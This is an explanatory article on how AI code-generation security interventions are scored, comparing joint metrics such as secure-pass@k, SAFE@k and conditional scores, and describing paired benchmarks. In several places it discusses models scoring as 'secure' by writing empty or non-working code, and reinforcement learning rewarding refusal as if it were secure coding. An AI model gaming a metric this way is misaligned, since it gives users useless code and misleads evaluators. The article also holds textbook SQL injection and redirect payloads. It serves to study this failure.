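# Scoring security interventions in AI code generation on both function and security

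## Secure code generation and the practice of scoring it on one axis

Secure code generation is the branch of AI research that tries to get language models to write programs without security holes. Models learned to program largely from public code, which contains many insecure examples. Researchers have therefore proposed many interventions, which are changes to a model, its prompt or the way it picks its output, meant to make its code more secure than the unchanged base model's. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven families and found that the latest releases write more code that both works and is secure than the earliest ones did. In every family, though, some of the working code still fails the security tests.

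Whether an intervention appears to help depends on how researchers score the code. For several years, they usually counted vulnerabilities in one set of programs and, if they checked function at all, used a different set.

### How a model writes a program, and how the program can be unsafe

A language model writes text in tokens, such as words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or runs of spaces. Given a prompt, such as a comment describing a task, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it picks an end marker or reaches the length limit. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random choice favours the most likely tokens.

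Because the draw is random, one prompt yields different programs on different runs, some sound and some not. Claims about a model's code are therefore about proportions, which researchers estimate by drawing many programs per task. The share of tasks a model solves also depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported that OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with a hundred. "Solved" here means that the program is functionally correct, or does what the task asks, which is judged in practice by whether it passes the task's functional tests.

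A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend. Researchers classify vulnerabilities with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of numbered weakness types maintained by MITRE. CWE-22, for example, is path traversal, where a user-supplied file name gives access to files outside the permitted folder. The catalogue groups narrow entries under broad ones such as improper input validation, so a single line of code can fall under several numbers. MITRE also publishes a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, from which early researchers chose their test cases.

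CWE-89, SQL injection, is among the best known. SQL is the language in which programs address databases. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that removes an email address from a mailing list, and the model writes this:

```python
def unsubscribe(db, email):
    db.execute("DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
```

The function joins the address into the text of the command. With an ordinary address it works. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address changes the meaning of the command: the condition becomes true for every row, and the database deletes the whole list. The standard remedy is a parameterised query:

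```python
def unsubscribe(db, email):
    db.execute("DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

The database now receives the command and the address separately, and it treats the address as data whatever characters it contains. There is a third way to be safe from SQL injection:

```python
def unsubscribe(db, email):
    pass
```

This version never accesses the database, so no input can exploit it, but it also doesn't unsubscribe anyone. A scorer that checks only for vulnerabilities rates it as highly as the parameterised query.

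Like the programmer in this example, the users considered throughout this field have no bad intentions. The aim is to keep vulnerabilities out of code written for ordinary requests. Whether a model refuses to write malware is studied separately, and Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) exclude work on misuse from *SoK*, their survey of secure code generation, unless it also aims at secure code. They warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, can conflate refusing with coding securely. A scorer can confuse the two because a refusal also contains no SQL injection.

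### Where the interventions act

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, by training it further on selected examples, often pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. Prefix tuning trains a short sequence of vectors that the model processes before every prompt, without changing the weights.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the vectors it computes internally as it processes and generates text. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, average a model's activations over secure code samples, subtract the average over matching insecure samples, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations during generation. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) builds its main steering vector the same way and tries strengths from one to ten standard deviations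 of the activations.

Constrained decoding changes how a code generator picks tokens. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024), a person with basic security training writes down what a safe solution must contain, such as a particular library function or a check on an array index. The decoder then has to find an output that satisfies those constraints.

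Prompting adds security advice to the request, which can range from a bare instruction to write secure code to a set of detailed rules. Retrieval picks the advice automatically by searching a store of security knowledge. For example, one method compared in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) inserts the five CWE descriptions that best match the task.

Feedback methods check the model's finished draft and return any reported problems to the model for revision. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes the usual loop, which ends when the checker reports nothing or the budget runs out. The checker may be a static analyzer, which looks for insecure patterns in source code without running it, or a set of tests that do run the program. A loop that relies on a static analyzer alone will stop at the empty `unsubscribe` just as it would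 at the parameterised one.

Prompting and feedback need no access to a model's internals, so they also work with commercial models available only through an online interface. Fine-tuning, prefix tuning and steering require that access, and constrained decoding requires at least control over how the model picks tokens.

### Copilot and the first security counts

Scoring by tests came first. In July 2021 Chen and colleagues released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Until then researchers had mostly compared generated code with a reference solution, token by token or by overlap, which penalises correct programs that are written differently. Chen and colleagues argued that benchmarks should run tests because human developers judge code that way. Their measure, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all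 the tests for a problem.

Descendants of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that had appeared in preview a month earlier. Security had so far received little attention. The Codex paper tested for only one kind of security mistake, badly chosen cryptographic settings. In August 2021, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues published the first systematic count of vulnerabilities in Copilot's code, in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each designed so that an obvious way of completing it could introduce a particular CWE, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. After discarding duplicates and programs that would not compile, they checked the remaining 1,689 with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyzer, or by hand where CodeQL could not decide, and found that about 40% were vulnerable.

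The figure pools three experiments. The share was 44% across 18 weaknesses from MITRE's list, 28% in hardware designs, and 37% in 17 variants of a single database task. That task, much like the one above, was to remove an address from all subscriptions. In its plain form, 6 of 25 completions were open to SQL injection. When the researchers placed a safely written database function higher up in the same file, none of the 18 completions was vulnerable, but when they placed an unsafe one there, 17 of 18 were. Copilot continued in the style of the existing code, which gave an early reason to think that prompts could change security.

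Pearce and colleagues acknowledged that they checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted, and did not check whether the program worked. If a prompt asked for a deletion and Copilot wrote code that created a record instead, the error did not affect the security verdict. They also resolved doubtful cases in Copilot's favour. If a completion built an SQL command unsafely but broke off before sending it to the database, they counted the program as not vulnerable because, strictly speaking, nothing could be injected.

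These rules were sensible for their purpose, which was to estimate how often a Copilot user would meet insecure suggestions. Counting unfinished code as safe could only make that estimate more conservative. The same rules become a problem when the count is used to compare a base model with an altered one, because an intervention then improves the score if it makes the model stop earlier or write a simpler program that skips the database.

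### SVEN and its two datasets

In February 2023, *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) presented SVEN, a form of prefix tuning, and made the comparison that set the pattern for later work. He and Vechev hand-picked 803 pairs of programs from public records of security fixes, each pair containing the versions before and after a fix. They trained one prefix to push a model towards secure code and another to push it towards vulnerable code. Each prefix added about 0.1% to the model's size.

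On the tokens that the fix had changed, training raised the probability of the version matching the prefix and lowered that of the other version. On the other tokens, it penalised the prefix for moving the model's token probabilities away from those of the base model. SVEN used this penalty to protect functional correctness. He and Vechev acknowledged that this protection was indirect, because similar token probabilities do not guarantee a working program, and they suggested training on test results as a next step.

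To measure security, they adapted scenarios from Pearce and colleagues, using 18 test scenarios that covered nine CWEs. They drew 25 programs per scenario, removed duplicates and programs that did not compile, ran CodeQL on the rest, and reported the percentage that were secure. Such a figure is called a security rate, and this filtered version later became known as the SVEN security rate, or SVEN-SR. For CodeGen-2.7B, an open code model with 2.7 billion parameters, the secure prefix raised the rate from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%. In one scenario, which asked for code to unsubscribe an email address from a database, the base model produced an average of 16.5 secure programs out of 25.0 valid ones. With the secure prefix, all 24.9 valid programs were secure.

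He and Vechev measured function with HumanEval. With SVEN, the share of problems that CodeGen-2.7B solved at the first attempt fell from 14.0% to 11.7%, and the share solved within a hundred attempts fell from 41.6% to 41.0%. They called the losses minor and concluded that SVEN preserves functional correctness. That is a fair description of the result at a hundred attempts, but at one attempt, which is closer to what a user of a coding assistant sees, the drop was about a sixth of the problems the base model had solved.

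They used two datasets for practical reasons. Security prompts came without functional tests, and tests for them were hard to write. The unsubscribe prompt, for example, did not specify whether unsubscribing meant deleting a row or marking it, and it assumed a running database server. When Fu and colleagues later wanted to test completions of this prompt, they first had to rewrite it to ask for a deletion and to use a database stored in a local file. Other prompts were too open-ended to test meaningfully. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) add in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* that some security datasets contain only fragments of functions, which are awkward to run.

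Functional benchmarks had the opposite defect. A typical HumanEval task is to write a function that adds one to every number in a list. Such a function opens no files and builds no commands, so there is hardly anything to attack. According to Dai and colleagues, nearly all code for such tasks counts as secure, which leaves no room to measure an intervention's effect on security.

Each dataset could therefore measure one property, and researchers set the two results side by side, but the results describe different programs. SVEN's figures also come from different sampling settings. The main security result uses a temperature of 0.4, while each HumanEval score is the best of four temperatures. More importantly, a security intervention most strongly affects security-sensitive code. It can break `unsubscribe` and leave the list function unchanged, in which case the HumanEval score would not change.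 If 92 of 100 programs written for security prompts are secure and nobody has run them, the number that are both secure and working could be anywhere from 0 to 92.

The true value for SVEN was surely not at the bottom of that range. He and Vechev printed examples in which the secure prefix led the model to use query parameters, escape user input before displaying it, or check an array index against both the lower and upper bounds. A competent programmer would make the same repairs, but the paper doesn't report how often the model made them. Empty functions also occur in practice. Dai and colleagues document a case in which a model without any intervention wrote a working program with a path traversal flaw. Under constrained decoding, the same model returned only the import lines and a function declaration with no body, and this counted as secure.

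Long after SVEN, many studies still measured function separately from security or not at all. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for making generated code more secure, more efficient or easier to maintain. Only 70 measured any of these qualities other than the one they were trying to improve. Nearly three in ten of the reported gains came with no figure for correctness.

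Fu and colleagues argued in 2024 that scoring security alone creates a "false sense of security", and when they re-measured SVEN with functional tests on the same programs, its advantage shrank considerably. The security prompts had no functional tests in 2023, so nobody could tell how many of the programs behind SVEN's 92.3% worked correctly.

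## The formulas for a joint score and what each one hides

Functional tests and a security check together sort programs into four groups: working and secure, working but vulnerable, secure but not working, and neither working nor secure. SVEN's 92.3% counted all secure programs, whether or not they worked. A joint score reduces the shares of programs in the four groups to one number that depends on both function and security, so very different sets of programs can earn the same score, and two sensible scores can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

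Suppose for now that the tests and the security check are always right. A model receives the `unsubscribe` task and writes ten programs, all different and all able to compile:

| | Secure | Vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Doesn't work | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Three programs use parameterised queries. Three more work but concatenate the address into the command, and the remaining four are empty or nearly empty functions.

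### Scores for a single task

The security rate here is 70%, although four of the seven secure programs do nothing for the mailing list. SVEN-SR, which excludes duplicates and programs that don't compile, is also 70% because there are none here.

The filters can change SVEN-SR a lot. Fu and colleagues describe a model that writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure program once. Removing the duplicates leaves one program of each kind, so SVEN-SR is 50%, even though a developer would receive a secure program once in ten requests. Nine copies of a secure program and one vulnerable program would also score 50%, so the metric can overstate or understate security. The filters also don't remove useless code. In another of their examples, a model with SVEN's prefix had to complete a function that pings a web address, and it wrote only comments, which contain no vulnerability.

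For function, the standard measure is still pass@k. If a model has written n programs for a task and c of them work, then

```
pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)
```

where choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain no working program. Researchers compute the value for each task and average over all tasks in a benchmark. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, which is 60% in the example.

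The simpler estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which uses the observed rate c/n, is too low on average. The failure term (1 − c/n)^k curves upwards as a function of c/n, so an observed rate below the true one raises the term by more than an observed rate equally far above it lowers it. The counting formula is unbiased. If each program works with probability p, any given group of k independent programs contains no working program with probability (1 − p)^k, so the share of all such groups with no working program has that same expected value.

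Fu and colleagues turned this into a joint score, secure-pass@k, by keeping the formula but redefining c as the number of programs that pass both the functional tests and the security check. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) calls the same quantity func-sec@k. In the example, secure-pass@1 is 30%. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five programs out of ten, and 21 of them include none of the three programs that pass both, so secure-pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

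That 92% is an unreliable estimate. If the model's long-run rate of good programs were exactly 30%, five fresh attempts would include a good one 83% of the time. The formula is right on average only because some other runs of ten would give lower estimates: 78% with two good programs, 50% with one and 0% with none. When k equals n, a task can only score 0% or 100%, depending on whether any program succeeded. Santos de Moura and colleagues criticise an earlier study for drawing ten programs per task and reporting k = 10. They draw 100 and use values of k up to 50, as do Peng and colleagues.

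Other scores start from the working programs. The conditional security score, secure@k_pass, is the chance that at least one of k working programs is secure. With c working programs, of which j are secure,

```
secure@k_pass = 1 − choose(c − j, k) / choose(c, k)
```

At k = 1 this is j/c, or 50% in the example. The complement of this ratio is the Conditional Vulnerability Rate (CVR), the share of working programs that are vulnerable. Santos de Moura and colleagues use the CVR together with the functionality-security gap, which is pass@k minus secure-pass@k. At k = 1 the gap is the share of all programs that work but are vulnerable. At larger k it is the expected share of tasks for which k attempts include a working program but none that is also secure.

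The table collects the values for `unsubscribe`, along with two further scores, a weighted sum and a product, whose faults come up below.

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Security rate, SVEN-SR | 7/10 | 70% |
| pass@1 | 6/10 | 60% |
| pass@5 | 1 − 0/252 | 100% |
| secure-pass@1 | 3/10 | 30% |
| secure-pass@5 | 1 − 21/252 | 92% |
| secure@1_pass | 3/6 | 50% |
| CVR | 3/6 | 50% |
| Gap at k = 1 | 60% − 30% | 30 points |
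| Gap at k = 5 | 100% − 92% | 8 points |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | (60% + 70%)/2 | 65% |
| Product of the two rates | 60% × 70% | 42% |

Every number in the right-hand column describes the same ten programs.

### What happens when scores are averages

For a single task, pass@1 times secure@1_pass equals secure-pass@1: 60% of 50% is 30%. It is tempting to apply the same rule to a whole benchmark, but there it fails. Add a file-reading task on which the model writes only one working program in ten, and that one is secure. The averages over the two tasks are then:

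| | `unsubscribe` | File reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| secure@1_pass | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| secure-pass@1 | 30% | 10% | 20% |

Multiplying 35% by 75% gives 26%, but only 20% of the model's programs were both working and secure. The product is too high because the file-reading task makes up half of the conditional average, even though it accounts for only one of the seven working programs.

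Pooling the programs avoids the mismatch. Four of the seven working programs are secure, which is 57%, and 35% of 57% is 20%. Santos de Moura and colleagues define the CVR this way, adding up the programs over a group of tasks before dividing. That gives 43% here, whereas subtracting the averaged secure@1_pass from 100% would give 25%. Both methods are valid, but pooling describes a typical working program and averaging describes a typical task, so a reader who doesn't know which one a paper used can't combine its columns.

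### Large k and rare successes

An intervention can move secure-pass@1 and secure-pass@10 in opposite directions. For example, a model that writes a correct and secure program 40% of the time on one task and never on another has a secure-pass@1 of 20%. Its secure-pass@10 is about 50%, because ten attempts almost always solve the first task and never solve the second. If an intervention brings the success rate to 13% on both tasks, secure-pass@1 falls to 13% but secure-pass@10 rises to about 75%. At large k, the score depends more on how many tasks the model can solve at least occasionally than on how often it succeeds.

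Wendlinger and colleagues observed such a reversal on CWEval, Peng and colleagues' benchmark of 119 tasks. Placing a comment that stresses security before CodeLlama-7B's prompt lowered secure-pass@1 from 19.0% to 13.1% but raised secure-pass@10 from 38.9% to 51.0%. The loss at k = 1 was in function, since pass@1, which measures function alone, fell from 40.5% to 27.4%, while pass@10 stayed at about 70%. The same comment cut Mistral-7B's secure-pass@1 from 17.0% to 11.8% and raised its secure-pass@10 from 35.8% to 46.3%. Llama 3.1 8B showed the pattern more weakly, and its drop at k = 1 was within the error margins. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite improved slightly at k = 1 and clearly at k = 10.

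Wendlinger and colleagues explain the result by saying that few programs pass under the comment but those few are of high quality. However, the score doesn't measure quality beyond passing. If the average success rate falls while the chance of at least one success in ten rises, the remaining successes must be spread more evenly over the tasks. The comment probably made the model succeed occasionally on tasks where its code had always been insecure, and made it less reliable on tasks it used to solve.

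In a milder case from their own results, Peng and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction to write secure code without vulnerabilities. For Llama 3.1 70B, the chance of a good program fell from 39.6% to 36.9% with one attempt but rose from 61.8% to 65.9% with fifty. A paper that gave only one of these results could report the instruction as harmful or helpful, depending on which it gave.

Santos de Moura and colleagues read k = 1 as the single completion that a developer typically accepts, and k = 50 as a measure of whether a model can produce a working and secure solution at all. A large k is therefore informative about what a model can produce, and it matters in practice if some checker can pick out the good program. Such a checker needs security tests as well as functional ones, and someone who asks a model for new code rarely has them. If a user draws five of the ten `unsubscribe`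 programs and keeps one that passes the functional tests, the draw includes a working and secure program 92% of the time, but the one the user keeps is vulnerable half the time. Wendlinger and colleagues likewise consider secure-pass@10 of little use to someone who wants code suggestions in real time.

### Scores with a moving denominator

A conditional score can rise even when the model writes no more programs that are both working and secure. Suppose an intervention turns the three vulnerable `unsubscribe` programs into empty functions. The three programs that still work are all secure, so Secure@1_pass doubles to 100%, the CVR drops to 0, and the gap closes. Secure-pass@1 is still 30%. The change has some value because users no longer receive working but vulnerable code, but the model writes parameterised queries no more often than before.

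An intervention can raise the conditional score while reducing the share of programs that are both secure and working. *DEEPGUARD* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Seed-Coder-8B for security, then repeated the training without the penalty that keeps it close to the base model. Without the penalty, the conditional score, secure@1_pass, rose from 93.2% to 98.5%, and SVEN-SR rose from 93.2% to 98.8%. But the share of programs that worked fell from 86.6% to 74.1%, and secure-pass@1, the share that were both secure and working, fell from 80.7% to 73.0%. The conditional score therefore makes the penalty look harmful, even though the penalty preserved nearly eight secure, working programs in every hundred.

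When a task has no working program, the conditional score is zero divided by zero. Fu and colleagues count such tasks as 0. Santos de Moura and colleagues leave the CVR undefined when a whole group of tasks contains no working program, and otherwise pool the tasks. If an intervention breaks the one working file-reading program in the example above, the averaged secure@1_pass falls from 75% to 25% when the task counts as 0, but only to 50% when the researcher leaves the task out. Counting the task as 0 stops a model from improving its score by failing completely on tasks where it tends to be insecure, but it also means that a low score can come from either insecure code or tasks the model can't do. The formula also divides zero by zero when a task has some working programs but fewer than k, such as one working program with k = 5, and Fu and colleagues give no rule for this case.

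The published numbers show that papers use the same name for two different calculations. Huang and colleagues define the score as an average over tasks, with unsolved tasks counted as 0, but their printed values equal secure-pass@1 divided by pass@1, which is the pooled version. For the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 69.59 divided by 91.00 gives the printed 76.47%. The same division doesn't reproduce the printed score in Wendlinger and colleagues' table. For Llama 2 without steering, it gives 62.4%, but the table lists 45.8%. An average that counts unsolved tasks as 0 would lower the score in this way.

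The difference can decide a comparison. On the benchmark of Fu and colleagues, Wendlinger and colleagues compared the security comment with their steering method on StarCoder2-7B:

| | Comment | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 19.6% | 72.9% |
| secure-pass@1 | 13.7% | 46.4% |
| secure@1_pass as printed | 32.3% | 61.0% |
| secure-pass@1 divided by pass@1 | 70.0% | 63.7% |

Steering scores far higher than the comment on the printed conditional score but lower on the pooled version, even though the comment produces less than a third as many good programs as steering.

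A conditional score is still useful to a developer who discards code that fails the functional tests and wants to know how often the remaining code is vulnerable. secure@1_pass estimates that rate, which secure-pass@1 does not. It also separates security from general programming skill, and Huang and colleagues use it for that purpose when they test vulnerability types that they left out of training. The score is informative when it is reported with pass@1, so that readers can see whether the denominator shrank. Santos de Moura and colleagues likewise always report the two scores from which they compute the gap.

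### Near misses and SAFE

Secure-pass@k gives no credit to a secure program that fails one test out of five. Dai and colleagues find this too strict, because a developer may be able to finish such a program by fixing a few simple lines. They propose a score called SAFE@k:

```
SAFE@k = (1/k) × sum over k programs of  secure × (e^t − 1) / (e − 1)
```

Here "secure" is 1 or 0, t is the share of functional tests that the program passes, and e is about 2.718. A secure program that passes every test scores 1, and a vulnerable program scores 0. The exponential curve gives a secure program that passes only some of the tests less than proportional credit, such as 0.71 for passing 80% of them and 0.38 for passing half.

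The "@k" in SAFE@k is misleading. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success among k programs, so it never falls as k grows. SAFE@k is an average over k programs, so if the programs are independent draws, its expected value is the same at k = 10 as at k = 1. SAFE@k is therefore comparable with secure-pass@k only at k = 1.

The two scores also rank methods differently. Dai and colleagues tested several methods on 1,201 tasks with CodeLlama-7B as the base model. The constrained decoding of Fu and colleagues scored higher than PromSec on secure-pass@1 but lower on SAFE@1. PromSec rewrites the prompt until a static analyzer finds no more problems. Dai and colleagues conclude that PromSec's secure programs come closer to the intended task even though fewer of them pass every test, and they regard SAFE as the more fine-grained measure.

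Their figures for GPT-4o on the same tasks are a reason for some caution. With PromSec, secure-pass@1 fell from 3.99% to 3.49%, while SAFE@1 rose from 10.7% to 12.3%. Function got worse, with the share of tasks solved falling from 8.7% to 7.3% and the average share of tests passed from 23.9% to 21.6%. SAFE@1 must therefore have risen because more of the partly working programs counted as secure. The fall in secure-pass@1 is weak evidence too, since it amounts to about six of the 1,201 tasks.

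How much credit a program gets for passing most of its tests depends on what the tests check. Suppose `unsubscribe` has five tests: the address is gone afterwards, other addresses remain, an unknown address causes no error, an address with an apostrophe causes no error, and an empty list stays empty. The empty function passes the last four and is secure, so SAFE gives it 0.71. With a suite like this, partial credit goes to the secure but useless programs that researchers introduced joint scores to catch.

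On hard tasks, an all-or-nothing score can also be so close to zero that it no longer distinguishes between methods, which is roughly what happened with GPT-4o above. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports results both by test and by task. In Python, GPT-5 passed 73% of all functional tests and 73% of all security tests, but it passed the full functional suite on 39% of tasks and the full security suite on 35%. Partial credit makes more sense for function than for security, because a developer can often repair a missing feature, while an attacker needs only one remaining hole. SAFE reflects this difference by keeping security all-or-nothing.

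### Weighted sums

Another way to combine the two rates is a weighted sum, with weight w on function and 1 − w on security. Success on one can then offset failure on the other. Consider three models. The first always answers with an empty function, which is secure but never works. The second always writes working code that is vulnerable. The third writes working, secure code 40% of the time and broken, vulnerable code otherwise. Only the third is useful to someone who needs code that is both working and secure, but with equal weights it scores 40% while the other two score 50% each.

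No value of the weight w puts the useful model first. That model outscores the empty function, which scores 1 − w, only if w is above 60%, and it outscores the vulnerable code, which scores w, only if w is below 40%.

The sum also doesn't measure whether the same programs are both functional and secure. With equal weights, it equals (100% + the share of programs that succeed on both counts − the share that fail on both) / 2. If, out of every hundred programs, a model writes ten more that succeed on both counts and ten more that fail on both, its score doesn't change.

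A weighted sum is defensible when its weights reflect real preferences. Equal weights mean that a working program with a vulnerability and a secure program that does nothing are each worth half as much as a program that is both working and secure. A team that reviews every output as a draft might accept something like that, but a team that ships code after a quick functional test would not. Patir and colleagues avoid choosing weights in their benchmark by reporting pass@1, a security rate and secure-pass@1 in separate columns.

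### Products of two rates

Multiplying the two rates prevents the most extreme cases of this, because a model that scores zero on either one scores zero overall. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* summarises its results with the product C(1 − V), where C is the share of outputs that an AI judge rates as correct and V is the share that CodeQL flags as vulnerable. On path traversal tasks, the unsteered Llama 3.1 8B had C = 72.9% and V = 32.9%, for a joint score of 48.9%.

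The product equals the true share of good programs only if correctness and security are independent, so that working programs are secure exactly as often as broken ones. The two rates alone don't settle whether that holds. Out of 100 programs, 72.9 are correct and 32.9 are vulnerable. In the worst case every vulnerable program is a correct one, which leaves 72.9 − 32.9 = 40.0 programs that are both correct and secure. In the best case the vulnerable programs include all 27.1 incorrect ones. The remaining 5.8 vulnerable programs must then be correct, and 72.9 − 5.8 = 67.1 good programs are left. In general,

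```
max(0, C − V)  ≤  true joint rate  ≤  min(C, 1 − V)
```

and here the true joint rate can lie anywhere from 40.0% to 67.1%.

Ranges this wide can make it impossible to tell which model has the higher joint rate. On the same tasks, a fine-tuned version of the model had C = 52.9% and V = 25.7%. Its product is 39.3%, well below the base model's 48.9%, but its true joint rate could be anywhere from 27.2% to 52.9%. This range overlaps the base model's, so the fine-tuned model may have written more good programs. On cross-site scripting, a weakness that lets attackers inject scripts into web pages, the two rates are enough to rank the models. The base model's joint rate must be between 35.3% and 45.1%, and the fine-tuned model's between 1.9% and 29.4%.

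Independence is a poor assumption in this field, and the product of the two rates can be too high or too low. An intervention that removes risky code creates programs that are secure because they don't work, which makes the product too high. In the `unsubscribe` example, the product is 42%, while the true rate is 30%. In Patir and colleagues' Python results, the product was too low for all ten models tested. The share of programs that were both functional and secure was slightly higher than the product for GPT-5 (14.8% against 13.3%) and about twice as high for Claude Haiku 4.5 (6.5% against 3.3%). Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce this pattern. If a model's code tends to be both functional and secure on easy tasks and neither on hard ones, function and security will be correlated across the benchmark even if they are unrelated within each task.

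The product is most trustworthy when one of the rates is close to 0 or 100%, because the bounds on the joint rate then nearly meet. For example, if no program is vulnerable, the joint rate is C. The product is also a reasonable fallback when researchers have only the two separate rates and can print the bounds beside it. When both verdicts apply to the same outputs, as in the steering study, researchers can count the programs that pass both checks without further experiments or assumptions.

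### Recovering the four outcomes

The four shares add up to 100%, so three numbers determine them if all three describe the same programs. The natural choice is pass@1, secure-pass@1 and the plain security rate. The table shows how to recover the shares from these, first for `unsubscribe` and then for GPT-5's Python programs in Patir and colleagues' results.

| Outcome | Calculation | `unsubscribe` | GPT-5, Python |
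|---|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | secure-pass@1 | 30% | 14.8% |
| Works but is vulnerable | pass@1 − secure-pass@1 | 30% | 23.8% |
| Secure but doesn't work | security rate − secure-pass@1 | 40% | 19.7% |
| Fails on both counts | 100% − pass@1 − security rate + secure-pass@1 | 0% | 41.7% |

The security rate has to cover every program, including duplicates and programs that don't compile. Wendlinger et al. and Huang et al. instead report SVEN-SR, which has a different denominator. Readers can calculate from their tables how many programs work and are secure, and how many work but are vulnerable. They can't divide the remaining programs into secure and vulnerable, so they can't tell how many programs an intervention made secure by breaking them.

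Benchmark averages at k = 1 also can't be converted into scores at larger k, because the latter depend on how successes are spread over tasks. The count of each outcome for each task is therefore the most useful thing a paper can release. With those counts, anyone can compute secure-pass@k for any k up to the number of programs sampled per task, calculate the conditional score by pooling or by averaging over tasks, and apply either rule to unsolved tasks. Computing SAFE also requires the share of tests that each program passed.

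## Benchmarks that test the same program for function and security

Every joint score requires checking the same program for both function and security. Each task in a paired benchmark therefore comes with functional tests and a security oracle, which decides whether a program counts as secure. The oracle can be a static analyzer, a test that runs the program on hostile input, an AI model acting as a judge, or a person. The first paired benchmarks, from 2024 and early 2025, mostly covered single functions. Later ones also cover changes to large existing projects.

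### Building one task

Peng and colleagues describe the procedure in detail for CWEval, and one of their tasks, on web redirects, shows the purpose of each step. Websites often take an address from a link and send the visitor there, for example after a login. If the site doesn't check the address, an attacker can hand out links that start with a trusted site's name but lead to a fake site.

The benchmark's author first writes a task description that could lead a model to introduce the weakness, without naming it. Peng and colleagues state in theirs that the URL comes from a user and that the program will redirect to it, so that a model can know the input is untrusted. They leave out all security advice, even words like "safe" in variable names, to imitate users who don't think about security. They also keep the task simple, try the description on common models and revise it if necessary,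 because an unaltered model should pass the functional tests easily. If the model then fails them after a security intervention, the intervention is the likely cause.

A simplified task of this kind might read:

```python
def redirect_target(url, domain):
    """A user supplied `url`. Return it if it leads to `domain` or to one
    of its subdomains. Otherwise return "/"."""
```

Next come functional tests that an insecure solution can also pass. With `example.com` as the domain, the function should return `https://example.com/home` and `https://shop.example.com` unchanged, and it should return `/` for `https://other.org`. This solution passes all three tests:

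```python
    host = urlparse(url).hostname or ""
    return url if host.endswith(domain) else "/"
```

If the functional tests also caught the security flaw, the benchmark would record a security failure as a functional one, and no program could count as working but vulnerable.

The security oracle has to catch it instead. A suitable test input is `https://notexample.com`, whose host ends in `example.com` but could belong to a stranger. The solution above returns it. A secure solution accepts the host only if it equals `example.com` or ends in `.example.com`, including the dot. Many other weaknesses don't show in the return value, so Peng and colleagues also observe the program as it runs. They set a time limit to detect inputs that make a program hang, inspect the data after an attempted SQL injection, and compile C programs with a sanitizer, a tool that reports illegal memory accesses.

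Finally, the author checks the task with two reference solutions:

| | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reference | pass | pass |
| Insecure reference | pass | fail |

Any other result points to a fault in the tests or the task. If the insecure reference passes the security tests, those tests are too weak. If it fails the functional tests, those tests overlap with the security tests. If the secure reference fails any test, the tests may require one particular implementation, or the task may be impossible to solve securely.

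Even a task that passes this check can't prove that a program is secure. Browsers treat a backslash in a web address as a slash, so they read `https://evil.org\.example.com` as a page on `evil.org`. Python's parser reads it as a single host name ending in `.example.com`, so the solution with the dot accepts it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) notes that a failed security test guarantees that a vulnerability exists, but no set of tests covers every malicious input. A security rate based on such tests is therefore an upper bound on the true rate.

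### Single functions: CodeGuard+, CWEval and SeCodePLT

Fu and colleagues built CodeGuard+ mostly by repairing existing prompts, 31 from Pearce and colleagues and 60 from SecurityEval, a 2022 collection of security prompts. The 91 prompts cover 34 CWEs in C, C++ and Python, and each is an unfinished program for the model to complete. This format suits small models that can continue code but don't follow instructions well.

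Fu and colleagues had to change many prompts before they could test the generated code. One C prompt only told the model to read 100 characters into a buffer, which left a test no output to check, so they added an instruction to print the buffer. They also replaced outdated libraries, and in at least one case this made the secure answer easier to find. A prompt about serving images from a folder used to import `send_file`, which is unsafe for this purpose. The new version imports the safe alternative, `send_from_directory`. The functional test accepts either function, but the name of the safe one now appears at the top of the file. Such hints matter less when comparing an intervention with its base model, since both get the same prompt, than when estimating how often a model writes insecure code unaided.

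The functional tests compare printed output, inspect a test database or file, or check whether the program calls a suitable function with the right arguments. For security, Fu and colleagues run two static analyzers, CodeQL and Sonar, and count a program as vulnerable if either one reports a problem. This way they don't have to write an attack for every task, and an analyzer can examine branches that no test input reaches. However, Peng and colleagues show that the relevant CodeQL rule misses slightly reworded insecure redirect checks and flags a secure one.

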